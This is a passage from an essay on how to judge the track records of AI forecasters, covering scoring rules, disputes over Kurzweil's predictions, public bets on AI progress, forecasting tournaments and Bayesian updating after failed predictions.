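Even neutral audiences may dislike repeated revisions when the stakes are high. A 2020 study by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner suggests that trust in science fell when scientists revised their COVID-19 projections, even though they were responding to new evidence. It is one of the few studies of forecasts, and its results are less encouraging than those from the studies of laboratory findings.

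### Fear and embarrassment

Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate how much a failed replication hurts. A later paper, *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, objects that their data clearly show only that scientists are worried. It adds that the worry may be justified, since Ebersole's participants did think less of a researcher after a failed replication. The objection is a good one because the scientists were only imagining failures. They expected a failure to hurt them more than it would hurt somebody else, but they may have been too pessimistic about themselves or too optimistic about the other person, and a real hiring committee could be harsher than either estimate.

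However, the objection applies mainly to the damage from the failed prediction itself. Forecasters have already suffered that damage by the time they decide whether to admit a miss that everyone knows about, and in the surveys, denial consistently makes it worse.

John's team asked 198 people to imagine changing their minds, or refusing to, after seeing contrary evidence. The participants correctly predicted that changing their minds would make them look more intelligent but less confident. Yet most of the entrepreneurs in the competition refused to back down, even though backing down would probably have helped them.

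John and colleagues think people refuse to admit being wrong mainly to avoid embarrassment. In their last experiment, 816 people took a position, read evidence against it and decided whether to change their answer. 56 per cent changed their answer when one stranger would see the decision, compared with 51 per cent when twenty would. Paying people according to how intelligent or how confident they seemed made no difference.

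This is weak support for the theory. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, and the payment was never more than 20 cents. But the theory is plausible, because a forecaster feels the embarrassment immediately, while any gain in reputation comes later and is hard to notice. If embarrassment is what stops people from admitting they were wrong, telling them that listeners respect honesty won't change much.

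Very little of this research follows real people for years after they admit or deny a mistake, which would provide better evidence. Participants mostly judged invented people and had nothing to lose by being generous. The competition and the Uber experiment measured real decisions, but neither followed anyone's career.

Ebersole and colleagues describe one real case. When two researchers failed to replicate a finding by the psychologist Matthew Vess, the journal invited him to reply. He declined, writing that he was dismayed by the result but that the researchers' interpretation was "fair and reasonable". Ebersole's team didn't measure the effect on his reputation, but they find it difficult to imagine that his response damaged it, and they are probably right.

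### When nobody is checking

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told participants about the failure. Outside the laboratory, most people never hear that a forecast has failed, so silence can be the forecaster's safest choice.

In the Austrian survey, hiding a failed second attempt lowered a researcher's perceived competence by 0.73 standard deviations, but only because participants knew about it. Publishing the failure lowered it by 0.14. As a rough estimate, someone who cares only about looking competent would therefore do better to hide the failure if the chance of discovery is below about 19 per cent (0.14 divided by 0.73). In the American figures, publishing raised the researcher's ratings, so it would be better even if nobody could ever find out about a hidden failure.

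Waiting for critics to find the error may hurt a forecaster's reputation even less. The Austrian participants lowered their rating of a researcher's competence by only 0.05 when the researcher agreed with critics who had already found the failure. A calculating forecaster could therefore say nothing, hope that nobody checks, and concede gracefully if somebody does. Participants would presumably have been harsher if they had learned that the researcher knew about the failure all along. But a forecaster can usually claim to have forgotten an old prediction, and that may be true, since people remember their forecasts badly.

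Admitting a mistake also draws attention to it. Suppose 10,000 people follow a commentator and 200 of them remember that she predicted a crash by June. If she admits in July that she was wrong, she may impress those 200, but she tells the other 9,800 about a mistake they didn't know she had made. She gains only if most of them think better of her for admitting it, which may be more likely with a neutral audience than a partisan one.

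Staying silent about a failed prediction is much less attractive when other people keep a record of it. Musk would gain little by keeping quiet about the dates he predicted for self-driving cars, which may be one reason he jokes about them instead.

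## How can a forecaster's record be kept and scored?

Staying silent about a failed prediction works only if nobody has recorded the prediction. Keeping a record is simple but tedious. The record-keeper has to collect all of a forecaster's claims, note each claim's wording, deadline and confidence, judge what happened, and compare the results with how well someone could have done with very little thought.

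### Collecting the claims

Famous futurists rarely publish a full list of what they got wrong. Luu, who graded several of them in 2022, notes that someone who gets only 4 per cent of 500 predictions right still has 20 successes to advertise, and that almost nobody will check the other 480. A record should therefore start from a set of claims that nobody chose with hindsight, such as every dated prediction in a book. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this easy by publishing dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promising to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years (Brooks 2020, *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*).

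The record-keeper should also define a prediction's terms before anyone knows the result. Users of the betting site Polymarket had spent more than $6 million on AI appearing on the cover of *Time* as its person of the year, but the magazine named the "Architects of AI" instead. Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both decided that the people who make AI are not AI, and refused to pay those who had bet on "AI", according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*. The bettors were furious. Both sides had a reasonable case because nobody had ruled on this possibility in advance.

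### Turning confidence into a score

Forecasts with probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 95 per cent chance scores 0.95² ≈ 0.90, while someone who gave it 60 per cent scores 0.36. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their claims.

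The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero or negative, and higher is better. In base 2, the score is measured in bits, and a forecaster who gave the outcome twice the probability that a rival did scores one bit higher.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Bits, event happens | Bits, event doesn't happen |
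|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.1 | −4.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minus infinity |

Suppose one person gives a 35 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive by some date, and another gives 80 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the second person scores higher by log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.35), or about 1.2 bits. If it does arrive, the first scores higher by about 1.7 bits, having given that outcome 65 per cent when the second gave it 20.

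The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat certainty. David Patterson gave "zero chance" to AGI not arriving this month. If it doesn't arrive, he will get a Brier score of 1 for that forecast, and better forecasts could still improve his average. His logarithmic score will be minus infinity, and no later success could improve that average. That seems harsh for a remark he may not have meant literally, so many record-keepers would prefer the Brier score for public figures, or treat "zero chance" as something like 1 per cent.

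Under both scores, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If a commentator thinks an event is 70 per cent likely and says so, her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 95 to sound impressive, it rises to 0.27, and if she says 50, she gets 0.25 whatever happens. Audiences rarely reward a forecaster most for saying what she thinks.

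Most public predictions don't include a probability, so the record-keeper has to supply one. Elon Musk wrote in 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year. If "probably" means 55 per cent, that failed claim scores 0.30, but if it means 85 per cent, it scores 0.72. Reporting both scores is fairest because it shows how much the result depends on the reading of a vague word.

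### Easy predictions

A simple count of hits ignores how hard the predictions were. Someone who makes seventeen predictions, each 90 per cent likely to come true, should expect about fifteen hits and, if the predictions are independent, has nearly an even chance of sixteen or more. Gary Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen is therefore impressive only if his outcomes were a good deal less than 90 per cent likely. Someone who got five right out of seventeen long shots, each with a 10 per cent chance, would have done far better than a person picking at random, who could expect one or two.

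In contrast to most futurists, the economist Bryan Caplan gets a score of 100 per cent from Luu, who attributes it largely to Caplan's habit of finding people who have said something wild and betting against them. One reader of Caplan's blog asked whether he would ever take a bet he thought he had only an 80 per cent chance of winning. Winning every bet when the odds are heavily in his favour is good evidence that he can spot a foolish claim, but it doesn't show how well he would do on a question that sensible people disagree about.

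A score needs a baseline because a forecaster can score well without skill. Caplan estimates in *AI Bet!* (2023) that at least 95 per cent of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver. If that is right, someone who gave every new technology a 5 per cent chance of living up to its promises would have an average Brier score of about 0.05, which looks excellent. One of his readers objected that such a person would be right at least 95 per cent of the time but would miss every technology that changed the world. A forecaster shows some skill only by scoring below 0.05 on the same set of technologies.

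For AI, the hardest simple baseline to beat is usually that the recent trend will continue. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, predicted that the top score on an index of many AI tests would reach 169 by the end of 2026. The top score when she wrote was 154, and it had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her forecast may well be right, but anyone could have made nearly the same one by adding another year's rise, which gives 169.5.

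### Ray Kurzweil's 86 per cent

The best-known dispute over a forecaster's record concerns the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects information technology to improve exponentially. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1990s book. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 per cent of the predictions.

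Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, repeated the figure and linked to a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia. Luu graded that list as it stood when Diamandis cited it, and found 4 correct out of the 59 predictions that he thought he could judge, or 7 per cent. (Including a few more that someone could argue for would make it 7 out of 62, or 11 per cent.)

Part of the gap between Luu's score for Kurzweil and the 86 per cent Kurzweil gave himself arises because they graded different predictions. Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009. Luu used a Wikipedia list that overlaps with those 147 but also draws on other books, and much of it concerns 2019. Luu was therefore wrong to write, in his review of Ed Zitron, that he had checked the "exact predictions" behind the 86 per cent.

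The rest comes from how the two men read the same words, as the predictions they both graded show. Kurzweil predicted that computers would range in size from rings and pins and credit cards to books. He marked this essentially correct, citing devices such as the iPod nano. Luu marked the version on his list wrong because the word "and" required every size to exist, and only book-sized computers did. Luu's grade is correct if the prediction is read literally.

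They also disagreed about how many people have to use something before it counts. Kurzweil had predicted displays that project images onto the eye. Some military units had them, and he defended the prediction by noting that he never said they would be common. Luu rejected a similar prediction about displays in eyeglasses because pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, when Kurzweil was writing. If a few specialist users were enough, the prediction would have been true before he made it.

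In other cases Kurzweil interpreted his terms broadly to make his predictions fit. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct, and his evidence included a jacket with 18 pockets for carrying gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He got close to twelve by counting the printer on a person's desk and noting that some devices contained more than one processor.

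Kurzweil was also generous about dates. He had predicted that the best supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He called criticism of this prediction unfair because IBM was building such a machine for 2012 and, he argued, his book had made its predictions by decade. He takes the same view of his bet with Mitchell Kapor over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film that Kurzweil made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the money, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

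He has a point, because Kapor's doubts went well beyond a four-year delay. But that doesn't settle whether the event came by the deadline. A record can reasonably have one column for whether the event came by the deadline and another for how late it was, as long as nobody presents the total of the second as the score for the first.

Luu made some ungenerous choices of his own. Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations a second. Luu conceded that this was technically true but left it out because he considers the measure meaningless. He also didn't check two predictions about tiny machines, because the others had gone so badly that he thought these wouldn't matter. Checking them wouldn't have changed the result much, but a grader who stops checking after making up his mind will sometimes be wrong.

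Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the study of famous AI predictions discussed earlier, got a more favourable result by asking other people. His *Assessing Kurzweil* divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group recruited through another website also rated them.

| Who graded | What they graded | Share judged correct |
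|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% correct or "essentially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| The separate group | The same 172 statements | 30% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 predictions from a Wikipedia list, many for 2019 | 7% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. The criticism of his self-assessment is hard to dispute, since both groups of volunteers put his accuracy at less than half of what he claimed. Whether he was an acceptable forecaster depends on how accurate his predictions would have been by chance, which nobody knows. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance, but when readers asked what chance would be, one person replied that the predictions were too varied for anyone to work it out.

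Splitting the predictions into separate statements also caused problems. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first part false and the second part true, which gave Kurzweil a score of one out of two even though the correct statement predicted little change. Another reader noted that many of the predictions were really one prediction about faster computers, so they would tend to succeed or fail together.

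The best suggestion came from a reader who proposed asking non-experts at the outset which of Kurzweil's next predictions they agreed with, then comparing their record with his ten years later. Another person replied that he might already be able to do this, because in high school he had marked in the margins of Kurzweil's book which predictions he believed. He thought he had left the book at home when he went to college.

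Holden Karnofsky had the same difficulty in a review of older futurists on his blog Cold Takes. Isaac Asimov got about half of his predictions right and Robert Heinlein about 35 per cent. Karnofsky called the general record "fine", but acknowledged that the word had no clear numerical benchmark. Luu objected that Karnofsky had left near misses out of the count. This raises everyone's percentage, because near misses should count as misses.

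### Two scorecards

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade in the following year's edition. They have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit. The authors publish a reason for every verdict, never edit the original wording, and tell readers to be suspicious of the partial hits because they award those themselves.

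The recent verdicts deserve more suspicion because a larger share of them are partial. Up to the 2024 edition, 8 of the 59 verdicts were partial. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, five were partial, two were hits and three were misses. The score for that year is 45 per cent if partial verdicts get half credit and 20 per cent if they get none.

They say a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. If their predictions had a 20 per cent chance on average, they should have expected about 14 hits, so 33 would be excellent. At 50 per cent, they should have expected about 34. They have not published estimates of these chances or attached probabilities to their predictions, so their calibration is unknown. With this record, they would be very well calibrated if they had been 50 per cent sure each time,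 but badly overconfident if they had been 80 per cent sure.

The scorecard is more useful for showing where its authors go wrong. On predictions up to 2024, they scored 75 per cent for what companies would do and 38 per cent for investment, counting half credit, although only four predictions were about investment. They often predicted events too early. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within the year. They still count that as a miss, although it had come true by 2022.

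In December 2024 Cotra answered a forecasting survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025, and a year later she compared her answers with the results. She had overestimated progress on almost every test of AI ability. The exception was a set of hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2 to 24 per cent a week after she answered.

Her worst error was in forecasting the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She expected it to rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. She could have blamed a misreading, because she had thought the question asked about revenue for the whole of 2025, which was close to $17 billion. But she remembered that she had reached her figure by multiplying the starting value in the survey, so the misreading hadn't affected it, and she wrote that she had "completely bombed" the question.

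She then found a better explanation. A friend who looked into it thought the starting value should have been about $6.4 billion, and the same multiplication would then have given roughly $24 billion. A forecast can fail because the record-keeper's data were wrong, so it makes sense to check the data before blaming the forecaster, although people are more likely to check when they have lost.

For 2026, Cotra gave ranges as well as single figures. Her median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue run rate in December is $110 billion, with a 20 per cent chance of less than $60 billion and a 20 per cent chance of more than $300 billion. If her ranges are well calibrated, about 60 per cent of results will fall inside them over the years. If nearly all do, her ranges are too wide.

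She also listed five things she was about 80 per cent sure AI would still be unable to do by the end of this year. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. After this autumn's results on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, that prediction looks wrong, which would give it a Brier score of 0.64. But she had said that she expected to be wrong about one of the five, so she is doing about as well as she predicted so far, though a critic who had read only the headline would have counted the miss as a sceptic's blunder.

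### Bets with agreed terms

Two people who bet must agree on the wording, deadline and judge before either knows who will benefit. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill, with three others, bet on whether AI would cause explosive growth by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records their detailed terms. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Measuring from the peak excludes a rebound from a recession. The terms name the official data series and give the estimate to use if the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent. They also specify that only humans count as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

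MacAskill's side put up $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, the bet is attractive to them if they think their chance of winning is above 20 per cent, and to Moll's side if they think that chance is lower. A bet therefore shows whether each person's estimate is above or below a threshold, but not by how much. MacAskill might also reasonably have asked for better odds, since money would be worth less to him in a world that had just become much richer.

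Caplan's bet about his own exams began in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to another economist, who can throw out an unfair exam.

Three months later, a reader gave the midterm to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, and would have had the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year and a B in three years. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. But the terms of the bet allow him to wait until 2029, and he refused to concede early because inflation was reducing what he would owe and he thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck.

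Not long before, Barnett had taken the opposite side when he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, offered a bet to people who expected AGI soon. Two people accepted. In November 2022 Barnett decided that he would probably lose. Although they didn't have to concede before the deadline, Barnett did so in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, according to updates at the top of *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*.

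Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, bet without money on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. Christiano gave this an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get one bit of credit if he won, which is the extra credit a logarithmic score gives for assigning twice the probability to what happened. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the contests.

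In July 2025 both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. The olympiad certified only Google's result, since OpenAI had not entered (Axios, *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete*, 2025). Christiano explained in a comment on the public betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that there had been some confusion about whether the deadline was the contest or the end of the year. The July results left little to dispute, however, and Yudkowsky seems to have won.

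Yudkowsky didn't win by much, though. Both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and his 16 per cent gives him a Brier score of 0.71 for this forecast, against Christiano's 0.85. Neither system solved the hardest problem, so Christiano's 4 per cent forecast for that problem scored well.

The result also depended on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If the organisers had chosen one more hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would have won without understanding AI any better.

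Another bet, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, is still open. It covers a list of tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027. Marcus separately predicted that no single system would manage more than four of them by the end of 2025, and Taylor graded that as correct because AI could do perhaps one.

Besiroglu wins his bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt if, by 2030, AI can produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. In February, Litt already expected to lose, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can only have strengthened that expectation. The proof doesn't automatically settle the bet, because a mathematician worked on it with Claude and somebody would have to establish the cost.

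### When the terms miss the point

Precise terms help only if they capture what the bettors disagree about. In 2008 Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but didn't formally leave until 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by about 30 days. His readers still argue about the result. The original disagreement was over whether the union was about to collapse, and it wasn't, so one reader thinks Caplan deserved to win and that a loss would have been a technicality. Another thinks one country's departure was a bad test to begin with.

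The bet described in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* has a similar problem. Remmelt staked $5,000 that there would be a crash by the end of 2026, against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus). They defined a crash as at least two of the following: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, or the chipmaker Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter. Neither AI company's revenue has fallen anywhere near those figures, so Remmelt is about to lose. But shares in AI companies could have halved this year without meeting the definition, and most people would have called that a crash.

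Some bettors reduce their own chances of winning by adding conditions. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling discusses a bet by the AI sceptic Freddie deBoer, who wins only if all the economic measures on a list stay fairly normal. One condition is that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs by February 2029. Kling warns that some obscure category might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000 for reasons unrelated to AI. He still gives deBoer about a 60 per cent chance of winning, though he doesn't agree with him about AI.

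The choice of judge matters as much as the wording. Karnofsky has bet Caplan that in some year by 2044 the world economy will have grown at least fourfold or shrunk by half compared with 2024. The terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* require only that this be "plausible — according to Bryan Caplan". Karnofsky evidently trusts Caplan, and a change of that size should be hard to deny, but strangers would be unwise to let one bettor judge the outcome.

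Caplan sees betting as a way to discipline everyday talk. He wrote an oath for bettors, which the forecasting site Metaculus quotes: "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." The economist Tyler Cowen, who lost a bet about unemployment to Caplan, complained that betting turns the outcome into a question "about the relative status of the people in question". A reader quoted the remark under Caplan's *Tyler on the meta-lesson of our unemployment bet* (2016), and another called it sour grapes. It may have been, but the problem Cowen described is real, because someone who has lost in public has one more reason to defend the old view.

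Winning a bet doesn't necessarily persuade anyone else, either. The bet in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had public terms and an outside judge, but Michael Vassar, who took the other side, still emailed the author to ask "how to turn winning these sorts of bets into people actually updating".

### Tournaments

Bettors choose their own questions, so nobody can compare their records. Forecasting tournaments solve this by giving everyone the same questions. The organisers write the criteria, participants give probabilities and revise them as news arrives, and the organisers publish average scores when the deadlines pass. The best-known tournament began in 2011, funded by an American intelligence research agency. Philip Tetlock's team won, and the team's most accurate volunteers became the first "superforecasters".

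A tournament makes cherry-picking almost impossible. The superforecasters can't leave out their forecast of a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would win an olympiad gold medal by 2025. That forecast scores 0.95, worse than Christiano's or Yudkowsky's. The superforecasters would need many successes on other questions to offset it, and the tournament's record shows whether they had them.

Tournaments work best on narrow questions with answers in a year or two. Luu quotes Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Luu also notes that superforecasters answer specific questions, whereas futurists and technology executives describe a whole future. Musk has never entered a tournament, and whether AI will remake civilisation is probably too broad a question for one.

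### Does keeping score improve judgement?

Limited evidence suggests that holding people accountable can make them think more carefully. In a 1999 review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that this happens when people know in advance that they must justify themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares about accuracy, and has views they can't guess. When people know what their audience believes, they tend to shift towards those beliefs. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to put the extra effort into defending what they said.

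An AI commentator with 100,000 subscribers usually knows what his readers believe and has already committed himself to a position, so answering to them could make his forecasts worse. Answering to a tournament organiser should be better, but tournaments don't prove this because organisers score everybody, leaving no unscored group for comparison.

Luu found that the more accurate people he studied were unusually hard on themselves. When he gave the programmer Steve Yegge credit for about half of his old predictions, Yegge thought people were being too generous. Kurzweil has never said that of his critics. But Luu says he picked his accurate forecasters from memory because he already knew they had done well. His finding is therefore only a hint that self-criticism helps, and it may be that accurate people find self-criticism less painful.

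A common objection is that keeping score will make forecasters vaguer. A claim that AI will "transform everything" can't fail publicly the way a dated prediction can. Zitron made fewer dated claims after his deadline for the AI crash passed without one. Forecasters can also choose safe predictions. The State of AI Report acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing", and it chooses riskier claims even though this lowers its hit rate somewhat.

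Safe predictions are easier to deal with than vague ones, because comparing scores with a baseline removes the benefit of playing safe, whereas a vague claim can't be scored. A record-keeper can at least publish the share of a person's claims that nobody could grade, next to the score for the rest. Suppose one commentator has an average Brier score of 0.20 on forty claims, and another has a better score of 0.10 on two claims but also made three hundred remarks about the future that were too vague to grade. Readers can then see that the second commentator's score covers very few of that person's claims.

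Probabilities should also make forecasters less afraid to be precise. Someone who gives AI a 70 per cent chance of doing something by June has admitted beforehand that it might not, so a miss doesn't by itself prove the forecast wrong. This works only if critics distinguish a probability from a flat prediction, and they often don't, as the press coverage of *AI 2027* showed.

A written record can also protect a forecaster from being credited with claims she never made. Cotra published low probabilities for several outcomes in 2026, including 10 per cent for AI research that could run almost without human researchers and 0.5 per cent for an irreversible loss of control over AI. She said some people act as though anyone worried about AI must expect it to kill everyone within minutes, so she wanted it on record that she thought "most likely nothing too crazy" would happen by the end of the year.

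## How much should past errors lower trust in new claims?

A score describes a forecaster's past claims, but listeners usually want to know how much to trust the next one. They can estimate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. They multiply their initial odds of one explanation over another by how many times likelier the evidence is under the first than under the second.

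### One miss, then some hits

Suppose there are only two kinds of forecaster. When reliable ones call something nearly certain, it happens 90 per cent of the time. When unreliable ones do, it happens 50 per cent of the time. A listener who knows nothing about a particular commentator gives even odds that she is reliable. (These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured them for people who talk about AI.)

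One of her near-certain claims then fails. Unreliable forecasters miss five times as often as reliable ones, so the odds that she is reliable fall from 1:1 to 1:5, or a 17 per cent chance. Each later hit multiplies those odds by 1.8, because reliable forecasters are right 90 per cent of the time on such claims and unreliable ones 50 per cent.

| What the listener has seen | Chance that she is reliable | Chance that her next near-certain claim comes true |
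|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 70% |
| One miss | 17% | 57% |
| One miss, then two hits | 39% | 66% |
| One miss, then three hits | 54% | 72% |

One miss badly damages her reputation, but it lowers the chance that her next claim comes true by only 13 percentage points, because even unreliable forecasters are right half the time in this example. The listener should have discounted her claims from the start, since a stranger's "nearly certain" claim had only a 70 per cent chance of coming true. She needs three hits to make up for one miss because she claimed to be nearly certain. If she had said "60 per cent", the same miss would have lowered her chance of being reliable only to 44 per cent, assuming such claims come true 60 per cent of the time for reliable forecasters and 50 per cent for unreliable ones.

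The example is simpler than reality, because real forecasters don't fall into just two kinds, and real claims about AI are seldom independent or equally hard. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. A listener who was 90 per cent sure that the forecaster was reliable before the miss should still be 64 per cent sure after it.

The biggest problem is that the result depends on how the listener heard about the miss. The calculation holds if he picked one of her claims at random and it failed. But suppose a critic searched twenty of her claims and reports only that at least one failed. A reliable forecaster would have at least one miss in twenty about 88 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one almost always would. This report should therefore lower the chance that she is reliable from 50 per cent to about 47.

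### Silence, admission and interest

Her response to the miss is separate evidence, mainly about her honesty. Suppose, again for illustration, that candid people admit a clear miss 80 per cent of the time, while promoters, who say whatever helps their cause, admit one 20 per cent of the time. Promoters are then four times as likely as candid people to stay silent. If she stays silent, a listener who began with even odds should lower his estimate of the chance that she is candid from 50 to 20 per cent, whereas an admission would have raised it to 80 per cent.

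Silence about a failed prediction is much weaker evidence against someone's candour when the prediction was obscure, because a candid person may have forgotten it. An admission is weaker evidence of candour when the person loses nothing by making it, as when Sam Altman said he was delighted to have been wrong about jobs. A false claim of success is probably worse than silence, which is why Ryan Greenblatt worried more about Dario Amodei's defence of his forecast about code than about the forecast itself.

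How much a new claim should change a listener's mind depends partly on the speaker's candour. Suppose outsiders think a company has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a product by June, and its chief executive announces that it will. A candid executive would announce this 90 per cent of the time if the product were going to be ready, and 30 per cent of the time if it weren't, because candid executives sometimes make mistakes. A promoter would announce it 90 per cent of the time either way. After the announcement, the listener should raise the estimate to 75 per cent if the executive is candid, but leave it at 50 per cent if the executive is a promoter.

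| What the listener knows about the executive | Chance that the product is ready by June |
|---|---|
| Certainly candid | 75% |
| Admitted the last miss (80% likely to be candid) | 68% |
| Stayed silent about it (20% likely to be candid) | 54% |
| Certainly a promoter | 50% |

A speaker's financial interest is a reason to give a claim less weight. How much less should depend on how easily the speaker could have said the same thing if it weren't true, so audited revenue should lose little weight and a predicted date for superintelligence should lose a lot. Even a promoter's announcement that deserves no weight doesn't make the product less likely to be ready. People often treat a sales pitch as evidence that the product doesn't work, which would make sense only if executives were more likely to make the pitch when it was false.

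A claim that goes against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Elon Musk's admission to investors that Tesla had missed its planned drive across America was more believable than the dates he had predicted, because a promoter had little reason to make it. Sceptics have interests too. Ed Zitron would probably lose subscribers if he decided that AI was a good business.

### Does forecasting skill last?

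The best evidence that reliability is not mostly luck, and so that track records are useful, comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in the American intelligence tournament. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent of its thousands of volunteers superforecasters. About 70 per cent of them kept that status the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have.

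Among all the volunteers, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next, so someone who was far above average one year could expect to keep roughly two-thirds of that lead. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports lower correlations from the same project, 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' rankings in successive seasons, which would preserve less than half of the lead.

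The superforecasters also had help from the project, which put them in elite teams where they could share information and correct each other. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created". A commentator who works alone, for an audience that already agrees with him, may be less able to stay accurate.

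A short track record is weak evidence of how accurate someone's future predictions will be. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) compared past performance with psychological tests as ways to identify accurate forecasters in a later tournament. The tests were useful when few results were available, but past performance became the better guide as results accumulated. A season of the Good Judgment Project included more than 100 questions, and very few public figures have made 100 claims about AI that anyone could grade.

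### From one subject to another

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project who did well on one region of the world also tended to do well on others, which suggests a general skill. But nearly all the questions were about world events within the next year or so. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts covered a wider range of questions and found lower correlations. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.39 between those experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty, and 0.53 between their calibration on short-term and long-term questions. If someone is well calibrated about elections, a listener should therefore expect their calibration about trade to be only somewhat better than average.

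People with good general forecasting records have struggled to predict AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems later reached on four tests, while specialists gave 24.6 per cent. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Four related results are limited evidence, but they are a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI than about elections.

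A person can also forecast technology well and economics badly. Geoffrey Hinton was much more accurate about AI's ability to read scans than about hospitals' demand for radiologists. Ajeya Cotra overestimated how well AI would do on most tests in 2025 but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Someone who knew only that she had overestimated AI that year would have lowered her revenue forecast, which was already too low.

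When judging a claim on one subject, it is better to start from the person's overall record and adjust it only as results in that subject build up. Keeping a separate record for each subject makes each record shorter, and a listener can learn almost nothing from five graded claims divided among four subjects.

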